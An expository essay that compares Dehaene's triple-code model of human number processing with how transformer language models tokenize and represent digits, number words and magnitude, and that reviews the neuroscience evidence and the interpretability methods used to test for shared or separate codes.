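# The triple-code model of number processing and its possible analogues in transformers

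## The three codes of the human model and how a language model takes in numbers

The triple-code model is a theory in cognitive psychology about how adults represent numbers. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed it in 1992, and in 1995 he and the neurologist Laurent Cohen assigned its parts to areas of the brain. According to the theory, people represent numbers in three codes: strings of digits, sequences of number words, and an approximate sense of magnitude, or size. Pathways link the codes, and each kind of task relies mainly on one code. Psychologists dispute parts of the evidence, but *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* describes the model as the prevailing theory of number processing.

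A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, also has to handle numbers in several forms, because the same quantity appears in its training text as 7, seven and siete. Nobody specifies how it should represent them, so researchers have started to look inside transformers to find out whether they represent these formats separately or in a shared way. Most of this work uses open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

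### What each code holds

The visual Arabic code represents a number as a string of identified digits. Cohen and Dehaene (1996), in *Cerebral networks for number processing*, compare it to an internal scratchpad that keeps the digits in their places. It suits calculation with long numbers, where each digit's column matters, and judgements of parity (whether a number is odd or even), which depend only on the last digit. Dehaene and Cohen place this code in both hemispheres, on the underside of the brain towards the back, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet.

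The verbal code represents 342 as a sequence of words with a grammar, in which "three" multiplies "hundred" and "forty-two" is added to the result. It is located only in the language areas of the left hemisphere. People use it to count and to recall memorized arithmetic facts, especially the multiplication tables. Cohen and Dehaene suppose that verbal memory stores these facts as short sentences such as "two times three, six", and that people must put a problem into words before they can retrieve its answer from there.

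*Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, by Dehaene, describes the magnitude code as a set of nonsymbolic points on a number line, where 9 lies just below 10. People handle these quantities much as they handle lengths or weights. They use the code to compare, estimate and calculate approximately, and *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* adds subitizing, the ability to take in a few objects at a glance without counting them. The code is located in the lower part of the parietal lobe in both hemispheres. Brain imaging later narrowed the location to the banks of a groove there, the intraparietal sulcus.

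According to Brysbaert's (2018) summary of the 1992 version in *Numbers and Language*, the quantity system is accurate up to 3 or 4 and approximate after that, with larger numbers more crowded together on the number line. Logarithms are a common way to describe this crowding. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) takes the distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ on such a scale to be $|\log a - \log b|$. With natural logarithms, 5 and 7 are 0.34 apart, while 95 and 97 are only 0.02 apart, although the difference is 2 in both cases. People should therefore find the second pair harder to compare, and close numbers harder to compare than distant ones, neither of which would obviously follow from representing numbers as strings of digits.

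### Routes between the codes, with 7 as the traveller

In the left hemisphere, two-way routes connect all three codes. The right hemisphere has the digit and magnitude codes, with a route between them, but no code for number words. Fibres that cross between the hemispheres connect the two digit areas to each other and the two magnitude areas to each other. The theory also places a control system over these pathways, in the frontal lobe and the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere. This system tracks the person's goal and activates the appropriate pathways.

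One of the left-hemisphere routes converts digits directly into words and words into digits. Dehaene calls it asemantic because it translates 7 into "seven" without accessing the quantity. The idea caused some controversy because the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues had proposed in 1985 that every number passes through a central representation of its meaning. Brysbaert reviewed 25 years of research and could list only five established findings about numbers and language, including the direct route. In the theory, this route is used only when the task doesn't require the number's meaning, as Myers and Szücs (2015) point out in *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*.

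When someone reads a printed 7 aloud, the visual Arabic code first identifies the numeral, as it does in every task with printed digits. The direct route then passes the numeral's identity to the verbal code, which supplies the word "seven". The magnitude code is not involved. Reading 342 aloud uses the same route but takes more work, because the reader has to parse the string and build a word sequence with its own syntax (Cohen and Dehaene, 1995, *Number processing in pure alexia*). The word "hundred", for instance, doesn't correspond to any digit in 342 and comes from the position of the 3.

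If the person instead has to decide whether 7 exceeds 5, both digits go from the visual code to the magnitude code. There they become two points on the number line, with 7 further along. The person needs words only to say the answer aloud.

Recalling 7 times 8 takes another path. A person identifies the digits in the visual code and converts them into the verbal code as "seven times eight". Rote memory then supplies "fifty-six", much like the next line of a nursery rhyme. To write the answer in digits, the person converts the words back into 56. Dehaene's lecture slides at the Collège de France (2008) show the same path for 3 × 9, with Arabic digits as the input, the multiplication table in the verbal system and speech as the output.

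This explains why the theory doesn't treat arithmetic as one ability. Schools drill multiplication tables, but few people memorise subtractions. To solve 7 − 5, a person therefore usually takes what Dehaene calls the indirect semantic route: the brain converts the digits into quantities, the parietal areas work out the difference, and the language areas name the result. People can solve simple additions from memory or by the semantic route, depending on how well they know them. A long multiplication such as 342 × 7 requires repeated conversions between the codes as the person recalls products and keeps the columns in order.

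### What happens inside a transformer

In its basic training, a language model learns to predict the next token, tokens being the chunks of text it takes in and produces. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the network receives it. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, chosen largely by how often they occur. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that tokens need not match words, syllables or letters.

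Each token has an identification number, which has nothing to do with its meaning. Cacioli found that in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, the token for 9 has the number 24 and the token for 10 has the number 605. The model uses this number only to look up an embedding, a list of values that represents the token inside the network. In Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, each list has 4,096 values. Training sets these values along with the model's other parameters. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, stress that this procedure has little to do with arithmetic, because no rule places the embedding of 153 next to that of 154. If the two end up close together, the model has learned this from how people use the numbers in text.

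The list of values for each token then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama model just mentioned. A layer doesn't replace the list. It computes some changes and adds them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a + m$$

Here $h$ is the list as it enters the layer, $a is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ is that of the MLP units. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, because whatever one layer adds to it remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. The values at one layer for one token are called an activation. An activation has thousands of values, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

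Attention heads carry information from one token to another. In "7 + 5 =", the equals sign contains nothing about 7 or 5, so a head at that position has to give weight to the earlier tokens and bring over part of what their residual streams contain. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) units work on one token at a time. Each unit responds to a certain pattern in the token's residual stream by adding its own fixed list of values to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response. A layer has thousands of such units. Arithmetic needs both components, roughly because the heads gather the operands and the MLP units compute with them.

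After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final activation and turns the scores into probabilities. It then adds one token to the text and starts again. An answer of several tokens therefore takes several rounds.

### How 342 reaches the model

Tokenizers split numbers in different ways, which *TokSuite* (2025) sorts into four types. Some split every number into single digits. Some separate numbers from the surrounding text and keep only the frequent ones whole. Some first cut long numbers into groups of three digits, then do the same with the groups. Others give numbers no special treatment, so a token can even combine digits with letters. Splits based on frequency can look arbitrary. For example, if the vocabulary lacks a token for 123, the string 12345 can be split into 1, 23 and 45.

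The most studied open models split numbers into tokens in one of two ways. Cacioli reports that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 use one token per digit, and that Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini do the same but add a token for the space before the number. Llama 3 has a single token for every number of up to three digits, as do GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 3 groups the digits of longer numbers in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), which describes an attempt to build a calculator into Llama 3.1.

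| Models | 342 | 3421 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini | space / 3 / 4 / 2 | space / 3 / 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4 | 342 | 342 / 1 |

In the last row, the token 342 in 3421 stands for three thousand four hundred and twenty, but the token alone doesn't determine this value, which also depends on how many digits follow. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) put commas into numbers, so that 3421 became 3,421 and the groups lined up with the thousands. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got much better at arithmetic as a result. The difference in accuracy between the two groupings was smaller in larger models, which may mean that they had learned to work around the problem.

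Tokenizers also split number words. According to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer never lets a token cross a space, so "three hundred forty-two" needs at least three tokens. It will often need more because the hyphen tends to split the last word, plausibly giving three / hundred / forty / - / two. The multi-word tokenizer lets tokens cross spaces and could in principle encode "three hundred" as one token. Italian writes the whole number as one word, trecentoquarantadue, which a frequency-based tokenizer may well split at points that don't match the boundaries between the numbers inside it.

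Tokens resemble the human codes only superficially. Three single-digit tokens look like the visual Arabic code, and a row of word tokens looks like the verbal one. Llama 3's token for 342 lacks even that resemblance, because the model receives a single identification number for the whole. A person can tell that 342 is even from the final 2, but for Llama 3 this information has to come from what it learned about that particular token.

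Tokenization also affects which models researchers study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its arithmetic experiments to a Llama 3.1 model because that model produces the whole answer to a sum such as 10 + 50 as one token. In a model that writes 60 as 6 and then 0, the components that do the sum are harder to separate from those that write out the result. The restriction is sensible, but it tilts the research towards models that receive short numbers whole, and findings from them may not apply to models that receive digits one by one.

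### One channel instead of several

The largest difference between a person and a text-only model is in their input, before any of this processing. People see digits, hear spoken number words, and see or touch collections of things. *Numerical Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of someone who glances round a stadium and can tell which team has more fans. The person needs no symbols for this, and mice and fish share some of people's numerical abilities. Dehaene took the quantity system to be innate, so on his account the magnitude code comes first and children later attach words and digits to it.

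A text-only model receives everything as tokens, through one table of embeddings. It gets the phrase "seven apples" without seeing any apples, and even a row of seven asterisks may reach it as a single token, depending on the tokenizer. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) makes the general point that language models lack the experience that shapes people's representations of number. If a model has a magnitude code, it must have learned it from symbols, such as prices, dates, scores and sentences that compare quantities. In people, the understanding of number symbols builds on the magnitude code.

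The contrast is a little less clear for printed number words, since readers see them just as they see digits. Even so, Dehaene reports that digits produce early visual activity on both sides of the brain, while printed number words produce it mainly on the left.

A transformer has no such division, since the same attention heads and MLP units can process both 7 and "seven". But the two start out as different tokens with unrelated embeddings, so some separation at the first layer is expected and is little evidence of separate codes. Any convergence in later layers does need explaining, because only training could have produced it.

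### Separable codes, and tasks that choose among them

A transformer reproduces Dehaene's triple-code model only if it meets two conditions. First, the codes must be separable, with digits and number words occupying different subspaces (sets of directions among the thousands that an activation has) and magnitude having directions of its own. Second, the task must determine which code the model uses, so that comparison draws on magnitude, multiplication facts on words and parity on digits. A model could easily meet only the first condition, for instance by keeping digits and words apart but converting every problem into digits.

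Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) mention the triple-code model in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, and their results show how easily the two questions can be confused. They put the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as English words, into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In BERT, a small model from 2018, the two formats fell into distinct regions. In a 7-billion-parameter math version of Qwen2.5, different tasks mostly used different subspaces. Hu and colleagues compared the tasks using only digits. They found that a model represents the digit 3 differently in a sum and in a comparison, but this doesn't show that either task switches to words or to a separate magnitude code.

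Models' behaviour gives a reason to ask whether they process digits and number words separately. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. The median model solved 87.4% of them in digits and 36.4% in English words. People also calculate faster with digits than with words, but an adult who can work out 44 + 22 can nearly always work out forty-four plus twenty-two. The models' gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reliably convert both formats into one common form before calculating. It doesn't prove that there are two separate codes, though, because a model might have a common form but often fail to convert words into it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers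 also use probes (simple programs that estimate a number from the activations) and patching (swapping activations between runs to see what changes).

Psychology also offers alternatives to the triple-code model. In McCloskey's theory, people convert all number formats into one abstract representation and calculate only with that. Jamie Campbell and James Clark instead proposed a network of representations, each specific to a notation, that can activate one another without a shared abstract representation. A transformer could resemble either. The triple-code model lies between the two. Digits and words can translate directly into each other, and the multiplication table is stored in words, but any task that depends on a number's size must use the one magnitude code that all formats share.

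## Evidence from people for and against three separate codes

Psychologists disagree on a central point about how people represent numbers, which makes it harder to judge whether a transformer represents them the same way. An adult can treat 7 and "seven" as the same number, but it is unclear where in the brain the two formats converge on a shared representation. In McCloskey's theory, they always converge. In the triple-code model, they converge when a task requires the number's size, and in Campbell and Clark's theory they may never converge.

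### What the theories predict for 7 and "seven"

McCloskey's group built its theory on patients with acalculia, a loss of number skills after brain damage. As Myers and Szücs recount, some patients could pick out the right answer to a calculation but couldn't say or write it, while others could produce answers but not recognise them. One patient could compare numbers well when they were written as digits but not as words, and another showed the reverse. The group concluded that the brain has separate systems for understanding, calculating with and producing numbers, and that these systems exchange numbers in a single abstract form. The brain would then process 7 and "seven" differently only until it had converted them to that form. Myers and Szücs object that the comprehension tests measured recognition, so the patients may just have had trouble reading the numerals.

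Campbell and Clark reanalyzed the reading errors in McCloskey's data. A wrong answer was more likely when it resembled the right one in several ways, for instance in shape and numerical size. If patients convert a digit to an abstract form before they speak, its shape shouldn't affect their answer. In their alternative, the encoding-complex model, the separate representations of 7 and "seven" can each support understanding, calculation and speech.

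Response times offer a way to test these ideas. Suppose someone has to decide whether a number is larger than 5. If both formats feed one magnitude code, the time $T$ should split into two independent parts:

$$T = e(\text{format}) + c(\text{distance})$$

Here $e$ is the time to read the number and $c$ is the time to compare it with 5, which is longer for numbers closer to 5. Words may take longer to read, but the delay should be the same for "six" as for "nine". If each format has its own representation of magnitude, $c$ can also depend on the format, so the delay may change with distance from 5. Psychologists call a constant delay additivity and a changing one an interaction. In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009) point out that the triple-code model, like McCloskey's, predicts additivity in any task that draws on magnitude, whereas the encoding-complex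 model predicts interactions.

The triple-code model allows more differences between formats in arithmetic, because they can arise in the verbal code. One such difference is that people calculate faster with digits than with number words. Brysbaert notes that people name both equally fast, so slow reading of the words doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a commentary on Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's article, Campbell and Metcalfe add that educated adults report counting or breaking up the problem up to 50% more often when it is in words. Even when people say they remembered the answer, they are slower with words, and the gap tends to widen with harder problems.

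This interaction is hard to explain with McCloskey's theory. It is also a little hard to explain with the triple-code model, which stores multiplication facts as words, so a printed "seven times eight" should be closer to the stored fact than 7 × 8 is. Campbell attributes the interaction to practice, because people see most problems in digits and may have learned a visual route from the digits straight to the answer. The triple-code model doesn't include such a route.

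Myers and Szücs found that a number's format can affect addition even after people have had time to read it. Twenty adults saw a number for half a second, as a digit or a word, followed by a second number and a proposed sum, and judged whether the sum was right. When the second number was a digit, they took 992 milliseconds if the first had also been a digit and 1,085 if it had been a word. They'd had 600 milliseconds to take in the first number, so Myers and Szücs infer that people keep it in memory in its original format. The difference disappeared when the second number was a word, perhaps because reading that word took long enough to hide it. Some of the difference may also come from the time it takes to switch formats. The result is a bigger problem for McCloskey's model than for Dehaene's, since people can do simple additions from verbal memory.

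### Signs of a shared magnitude code

Number comparison fits the triple-code model better. People are slower to compare numbers that are close together, which psychologists call the distance effect. In several experiments, this effect followed the same curve for digits and words. People also tend to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. In one experiment, this bias was equally strong for digits, printed words, spoken words and the dots on dice.

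Priming gives stronger evidence. In a 2001 experiment that Dehaene describes in his own commentary, he and Lionel Naccache flashed a number too briefly for people to notice it, then showed a second number for them to compare. They measured brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. When the hidden and visible numbers were the same quantity, people answered faster and the intraparietal sulcus was less active on both sides. No other part of the brain showed this drop. The results were the same whether the two numbers shared a format or one was a digit and the other a word. Neuroscientists usually read such a drop, called repetition suppression, as a sign that the same neurons have responded twice.

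The direct route between digits and words could produce some of this priming, since a hidden 7 might call up "seven" without any sense of its size. But Reynvoet and colleagues later found that the speed-up varies smoothly with the numerical distance between the two. Translation between numerals alone would not explain why a hidden 6 helps with "seven" more than a hidden 2 does.

Dehaene also cites an experiment with Evelyn Eger that used the same logic as training a probe on one format and testing it on another. They trained a classifier on activity in the intraparietal sulcus to identify which digit a person was holding in mind. The classifier could then identify numbers that people had seen as dots.

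### How separate neurons can look like one code

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh don't dispute most of these results, but they doubt that the results establish a single code. They call a representation abstract only if the neurons that encode a quantity are insensitive to its format. A brain with one set of neurons for the size of 7 and another for the size of "seven" would still judge that each is larger than 6. It could also produce the same distance effect for both formats, so matching effects don't prove that the neurons are the same.

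The statistical evidence is also weak, because additivity means finding no interaction, and an experiment can miss an interaction if it has too few participants or an insensitive task. Brain scans can miss differences too. A voxel, the smallest volume that an fMRI scan distinguishes, contains about 1.25 million neurons by Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's figure. Separate neurons for digits and words could lie side by side in the same voxel, and the scan would show one active spot.

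They also suspect that the usual tasks create the shared code, because someone who has to compare 7 with "six" may connect the two formats only to do the task. They therefore prefer experiments in which the number's value is irrelevant. In one such experiment, by Ito and Hatta, Japanese participants judged which of two written numbers was physically larger. The numerical values interfered with this judgement when the numbers were written as digits or in kanji, but not when they were written in kana, a script that spells out sounds.

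Several other results point the same way:

- Cohen Kadosh and colleagues showed people pairs of numbers in an fMRI scanner. In the right intraparietal sulcus, repeating a quantity reduced activity only when a digit followed a digit.
- Members of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, placed numbers on a line. Those with more schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly but crowded the larger numbers together when they heard them in Mundurucu, so two words for four ended up in different places.
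- Diester and Nieder taught two monkeys to match the digits 1 to 4 with dots and recorded from single neurons. Most number-selective neurons in the parietal cortex responded to digits or to dots, and hardly any to both.

An experiment with magnetic stimulation comes closest to showing that the brain represents the digit 7 and the word "seven" separately. Participants watched the digit 7 for 45 seconds and then judged whether two numerals looked the same, while the researchers stimulated the left intraparietal sulcus. The stimulation affected responses to digits, most of all to 7 and less to numbers further from it, but not responses to words. After participants had watched a number word instead, the pattern reversed. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh reported this work before its publication, but it is stronger evidence than a scan because stimulation changes neural activity.

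Based on this evidence, they propose that the brain processes numbers in two stages. It first represents a number's size automatically, in a way specific to the format. If the task calls for it, a slower, deliberate process then builds a representation shared across formats, with help from the prefrontal cortex.

### The replies

Dehaene mainly answers that people also process hidden primes automatically, since they can't deliberately process a number they haven't noticed, yet the priming crosses formats. He attributes most format effects to processing that happens before the magnitude code. Number words take longer to identify than digits, especially when the words are long, and this can create an interaction without a second magnitude code. Learning symbols may also make the same neurons respond more precisely, which would explain the evenly spaced Portuguese words.

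In monkeys, some prefrontal neurons had the same tuning for a digit and for the matching number of dots. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh suggested that these neurons reflect a similar response strategy for the two formats. Dehaene replies that the monkeys would then need a separate strategy for every number.

Cantlon and colleagues question whether the interactions are evidence of separate codes. If digits are so easy that people already respond as fast as they can, numerical distance has little room to slow them down, and the formats differ for reasons unrelated to codes. They also think that perhaps no representation could meet the standard of identical responses from identical neurons. Infants and animals match numbers of sights and sounds without symbols, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstraction comes late and takes deliberate effort. Ansari asks how separate codes would develop,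 given that children seem to learn what digits mean by connecting them to number words they already know.

Dale Cohen found that digits with similar values also tend to look alike, with a correlation of 0.62 between his measures of visual similarity and numerical distance. When people judged whether two digits were the same, visual similarity explained their response times but numerical distance didn't. Some apparent distance effects may therefore come from visual similarity. Visual similarity can't easily explain priming between digits and words, though, because 6 looks nothing like "seven".

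The priming results could also arise if each format had its own neurons, with connections between the two groups so dense that activity in one spread to the other almost at once. Repetition suppression would then cross formats without any shared neurons. Piazza and colleagues raised this possibility about their own data on dots and digits. In ordinary behaviour, two codes linked this tightly would be hard to distinguish from a single code. The difference would show only if something disrupted one code and spared the other, as the magnetic stimulation seems to have done.

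### Imaging and recording all three codes

The triple-code model dates from 1992, but an fMRI experiment on adults covered all three codes only much later. Skagenholt, Träff and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition*, scanned 46 adults as they chose the larger of two digits, two printed number words or two sets of dots. In a control task, participants picked the capital letter from a pair. Half the blocks used close pairs, such as 4 and 5, and the other half used distant ones, such as 3 and 7.

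Some of the predicted areas did respond. A cluster in the right inferior temporal gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to digits than to words or dots. However, it covered only two voxels and appeared only after the researchers tripled the radius of their search area. Number words activated parts of the left-hemisphere language areas. One of these parts, in the left middle temporal gyrus, responded more to digits and words than to dots.

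The evidence for the magnitude code was weaker. Digits and words activated a tiny part of the right intraparietal sulcus compared with the control task, but dots, which should depend on the magnitude code most directly, produced no significant activity there. The control task may partly explain this. Swedish speakers call capitals "large letters", so choosing one could have required a judgement of size and cancelled out some of the activity.

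The same spot in the left intraparietal sulcus was more active for close pairs than for distant ones in all three formats. But this result used a lenient threshold that didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. When Skagenholt and colleagues applied a correction, only one voxel of overlap remained. Participants also answered close pairs of digits faster than distant ones (460 versus 483 milliseconds), the reverse of the usual distance effect, so it is hard to be confident that the contrast measured the difficulty of comparing magnitudes.

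*Numerical cognition* (Faye, Jacquin-Courtois and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 28 imaging studies, 12 magnetic stimulation studies and 12 patient studies. Symbols and nonsymbolic quantities such as dots both activated the intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain, and no part of the parietal cortex responded more to one than to the other. Magnetic stimulation of the sulcus disrupted both symbolic and nonsymbolic tasks. An earlier meta-analysis had found parietal differences between symbols and dots, which Faye and colleagues attributed mainly to its looser threshold and its choice of tasks.

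They conclude that the sulcus holds a single format-independent code. Their data don't fully support this, because separate but intermingled groups of neurons would also produce overlapping activity. Their symbolic category also combines digits with number words, so the comparison doesn't show whether 7 and "seven" share a code. When Bulthé and colleagues examined patterns across voxels rather than overall activity, they found no overlap between digits and dots in this region.

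Electrodes inside the brain record neural activity directly. *Investigating the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition using stereotactic electroencephalography* (Rockhill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 13 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The patients saw digits and dots and heard spoken numbers and series of beeps, all representing quantities from one to nine. For each electrode contact, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the presentation of a number from the pause between trials.

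| Format | Contacts with significant results, out of 2,567 |
|---|---|
| Digits | 360 |
| Dots | 342 |
| Spoken numbers | 962 |
| Beeps | 781 |
| All four formats | 74 |

If the four sets of contacts were unrelated, only about five would have belonged to all of them, so chance is a poor explanation for the 74 that did. But the shared contacts may not represent number. The classifier never had to distinguish 3 from 7, and every picture and sound presented to the patients was a number, so a contact that responds to any new event would pass the test. The results do fit the broad map of the triple-code model, with high classifier accuracy in parietal areas for dots and in auditory areas for spoken numbers. Rockhill and colleagues also found strong responses to spoken numbers and beeps in the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain that the model's original map leaves out. They link this to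 earlier high-field MRI work in which the putamen responded selectively to particular numbers of things people felt by touch.

### What brain damage separates

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not which ones are necessary for it. Studies of patients with brain damage can test this, and they support distinct systems better than scans do. In the studies that Faye and colleagues reviewed, people with left-hemisphere damage did worse than healthy controls on 19 of 22 tasks with symbols, and people with right-hemisphere damage did worse on 14 of 40. The pattern reversed for nonsymbolic quantities, with deficits on 1 of 3 tasks after left-sided damage and 5 of 6 after right-sided damage. Although these nonsymbolic counts are very small, Faye and colleagues suggest that the left intraparietal sulcus may be more involved in processing symbols and the right one in processing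 dots, which departs from a magnitude code that treats all formats alike.

*The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) reviews 27 single cases, focusing on the left parietal lobe. Only 4 of the 25 patients tested on approximation had trouble with it, and all 4 had clear damage to the intraparietal sulcus. Calculation was impaired in 22 of the 27 patients, and if anything more often in those without clear damage to the sulcus. So approximation depends on this area in a way that exact arithmetic doesn't seem to. But half of the eight patients with clear damage there could still approximate, possibly because the right hemisphere took over.

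The same researchers then studied 104 survivors of left-hemisphere strokes in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*. They tested approximation by having participants choose the larger of two clouds of dots, and exact number skills by having them recognise and write numerals and solve short calculations. Poor approximation was associated with damage mainly in the parietal lobe, including the intraparietal sulcus, while poor exact skills were associated with damage in frontal and temporal language areas.

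None of the brain areas linked to approximation survived a correction for chance clusters. The main area linked to exact skills did, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for the severity of each person's aphasia (loss of language). That is roughly what one would expect if exact number skills rely on language. But the approximation test used only dots and the exact tests used only symbols, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the format. It also doesn't show whether digits and words lead to the same sense of size.

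### From digits to words without magnitude

The direct route is easier to test. If people can turn 7 into "seven" without accessing its magnitude, some patients should be able to read numbers aloud without knowing how large they are. Skagenholt and colleagues describe one of Dehaene's patients, Mr M, who had damage to the right inferior parietal cortex. He read digits and number words effortlessly but had largely lost the ability to compare them, and couldn't say which number was closest to another. Another patient, whose dementia had damaged the left temporal lobe, could still judge the relative size of numerals and dots but struggled to produce and understand number words.

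The 27 parietal cases are consistent with this. Of the 22 patients tested on converting numbers between formats, 11 had difficulty, and damage to the left intraparietal sulcus made no significant difference. This support is only indirect, since an intact right hemisphere might still have supplied the magnitude.

Experiments on healthy people first seemed to count against a direct route. In 2001 Fias, Reynvoet and Brysbaert showed people a digit and a number word together and asked them to name one. People named the digit faster when the word stood for the same number, but the digit had no such effect on naming the word. When people judged instead whether a number was odd or even, each format interfered equally with the other. The researchers concluded that people have to understand a digit before they can name it, as they do with a picture.

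Herrera and Macizo (2012) tested directly whether people name digits the way they name pictures. People name pictures more slowly when all of them come from one category, such as animals, because the related meanings compete. They name words faster when the words share a category, and digits showed the same pattern as words. This result helped to persuade Brysbaert, who had worked on the 2001 experiment, that the direct route exists. The evidence shows that people can use this route, but a digit's magnitude may still become active when they do.

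### One magnitude code or two

A single system for all number tasks can't easily explain the patients' deficits. Mr M could read numbers but not compare them, and other patients can compare but not calculate. The systems also interact, since a hidden digit speeds up a judgement about a number word. There is therefore good evidence for partly distinct systems with fast links between them, even if their positions in the brain are less tidy than in Dehaene and Cohen's map.

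It is still unclear whether digits and number words activate the same magnitude code. Little of the evidence bears on this question, because many studies compare symbols with dots or treat digits and words as one category. Experiments that compare 7 with "seven" have produced conflicting results. Naccache and Dehaene found repetition suppression across the two formats, while Cohen Kadosh and colleagues found that in the right hemisphere it occurred only between digits. A transformer with one magnitude representation for both formats would match Dehaene's account of people, but having two closely linked representations would not show that a transformer differs from people.

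## Tests that tell separate codes from a shared one

In an open transformer, researchers can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them, which brain scans don't allow. The results are still hard to interpret, because the same activations can seem to hold a shared code on one test and separate codes on another.

### Three ways to represent 7 and "seven"

Suppose a model reads each number from 1 to 9 once as a digit and once as a word, and a researcher records the activations at one layer. This gives nine digit points and nine word points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

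If the model has separate codes, its representations of digits and number words lie in different subspaces and have different layouts. Digits might form a line ordered by size, while words cluster by how people use them in text. If the model has one merged code, 7 and "seven" lie at the same point or differ only by a shift that marks the format and is the same for every number. The third possibility is separate subspaces with the same layout, where the words form a copy of the digits' line that points in another direction.

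A single transformer can have both separate and shared codes. The triple-code model combines separate codes for digit strings and word sequences with a shared code for size, so a test's result can depend on which property it measures and at which layer.

### Two cases on paper

Two hypothetical models with two-dimensional activations $(x, y)$ show how the tests can disagree. In case A, the digit $n$ lies at $(n, 0)$ and the word for it at $(0, n)$, so 7 is at $(7, 0)$ and "seven" is at $(0, 7)$. Digits and words occupy separate subspaces with the same layout. In case B, the digit lies at $(n, 0)$ and the word at $(n, 1)$, which is a merged code with a fixed shift.

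A pooled probe, trained on both formats together, decodes the number perfectly in both cases. In case A it can compute $x + y$, which gives 7 for both 7 and "seven", and in case B it only needs $x$.

If the probe is trained on digits alone, the training data in case A don't determine the weight on $y$, because every digit has $y = 0$. This means $x$, $x + y$ and $x - 5y$ all fit equally well. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights, which here is $x$. This probe returns 0 for every word in case A and the right number for every word in case B.

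A plot of case B would still show two separate rows of points, and $y$ alone would identify the format without error. Moving the words to $(n, 100)$ would put the rows far apart, but transfer would still be perfect. So the distinct regions Hu and colleagues found for digits and words in BERT don't show that the formats have separate codes for value, just as a good pooled probe doesn't show that they share one.

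### Probes and their transfer

A linear probe predicts a number's value $v_i$ from its activation $a_i$ with a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Fitting it means finding the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (v_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. The method is ordinary least squares when $\lambda = 0$ and ridge regression when $\lambda$ is positive. The value can be the number itself or its logarithm. Researchers often score the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In case A, the digit probe scores −3.75 on the words.

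A pooled probe can score well by adding up unrelated directions, as $x + y$ does. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained one on Mistral 7B using both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². It reached an $R^2$ above 0.998, but probes trained on one notation and tested on the other scored only 0.56 and 0.34.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity. In the paper, probes on a vision transformer with random weights recovered the positions of objects in images with an $R^2$ of 0.66. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a fairer baseline for a probe's score than zero.

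Probes can also pick up something correlated with the target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may depend on the identity of the word instead. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a probe for number size might partly be detecting frequency.

Probe transfer avoids some of this. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used it on recordings from monkeys in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They call a variable abstract if a decoder trained to read it under some conditions also works under others. If each condition produced a random pattern of activity, a decoder trained on all of them could still succeed, but transfer would be at chance. For numbers, the conditions are the formats. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), for instance, applies probes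 trained on digits to the words from "zero" to "fifty".

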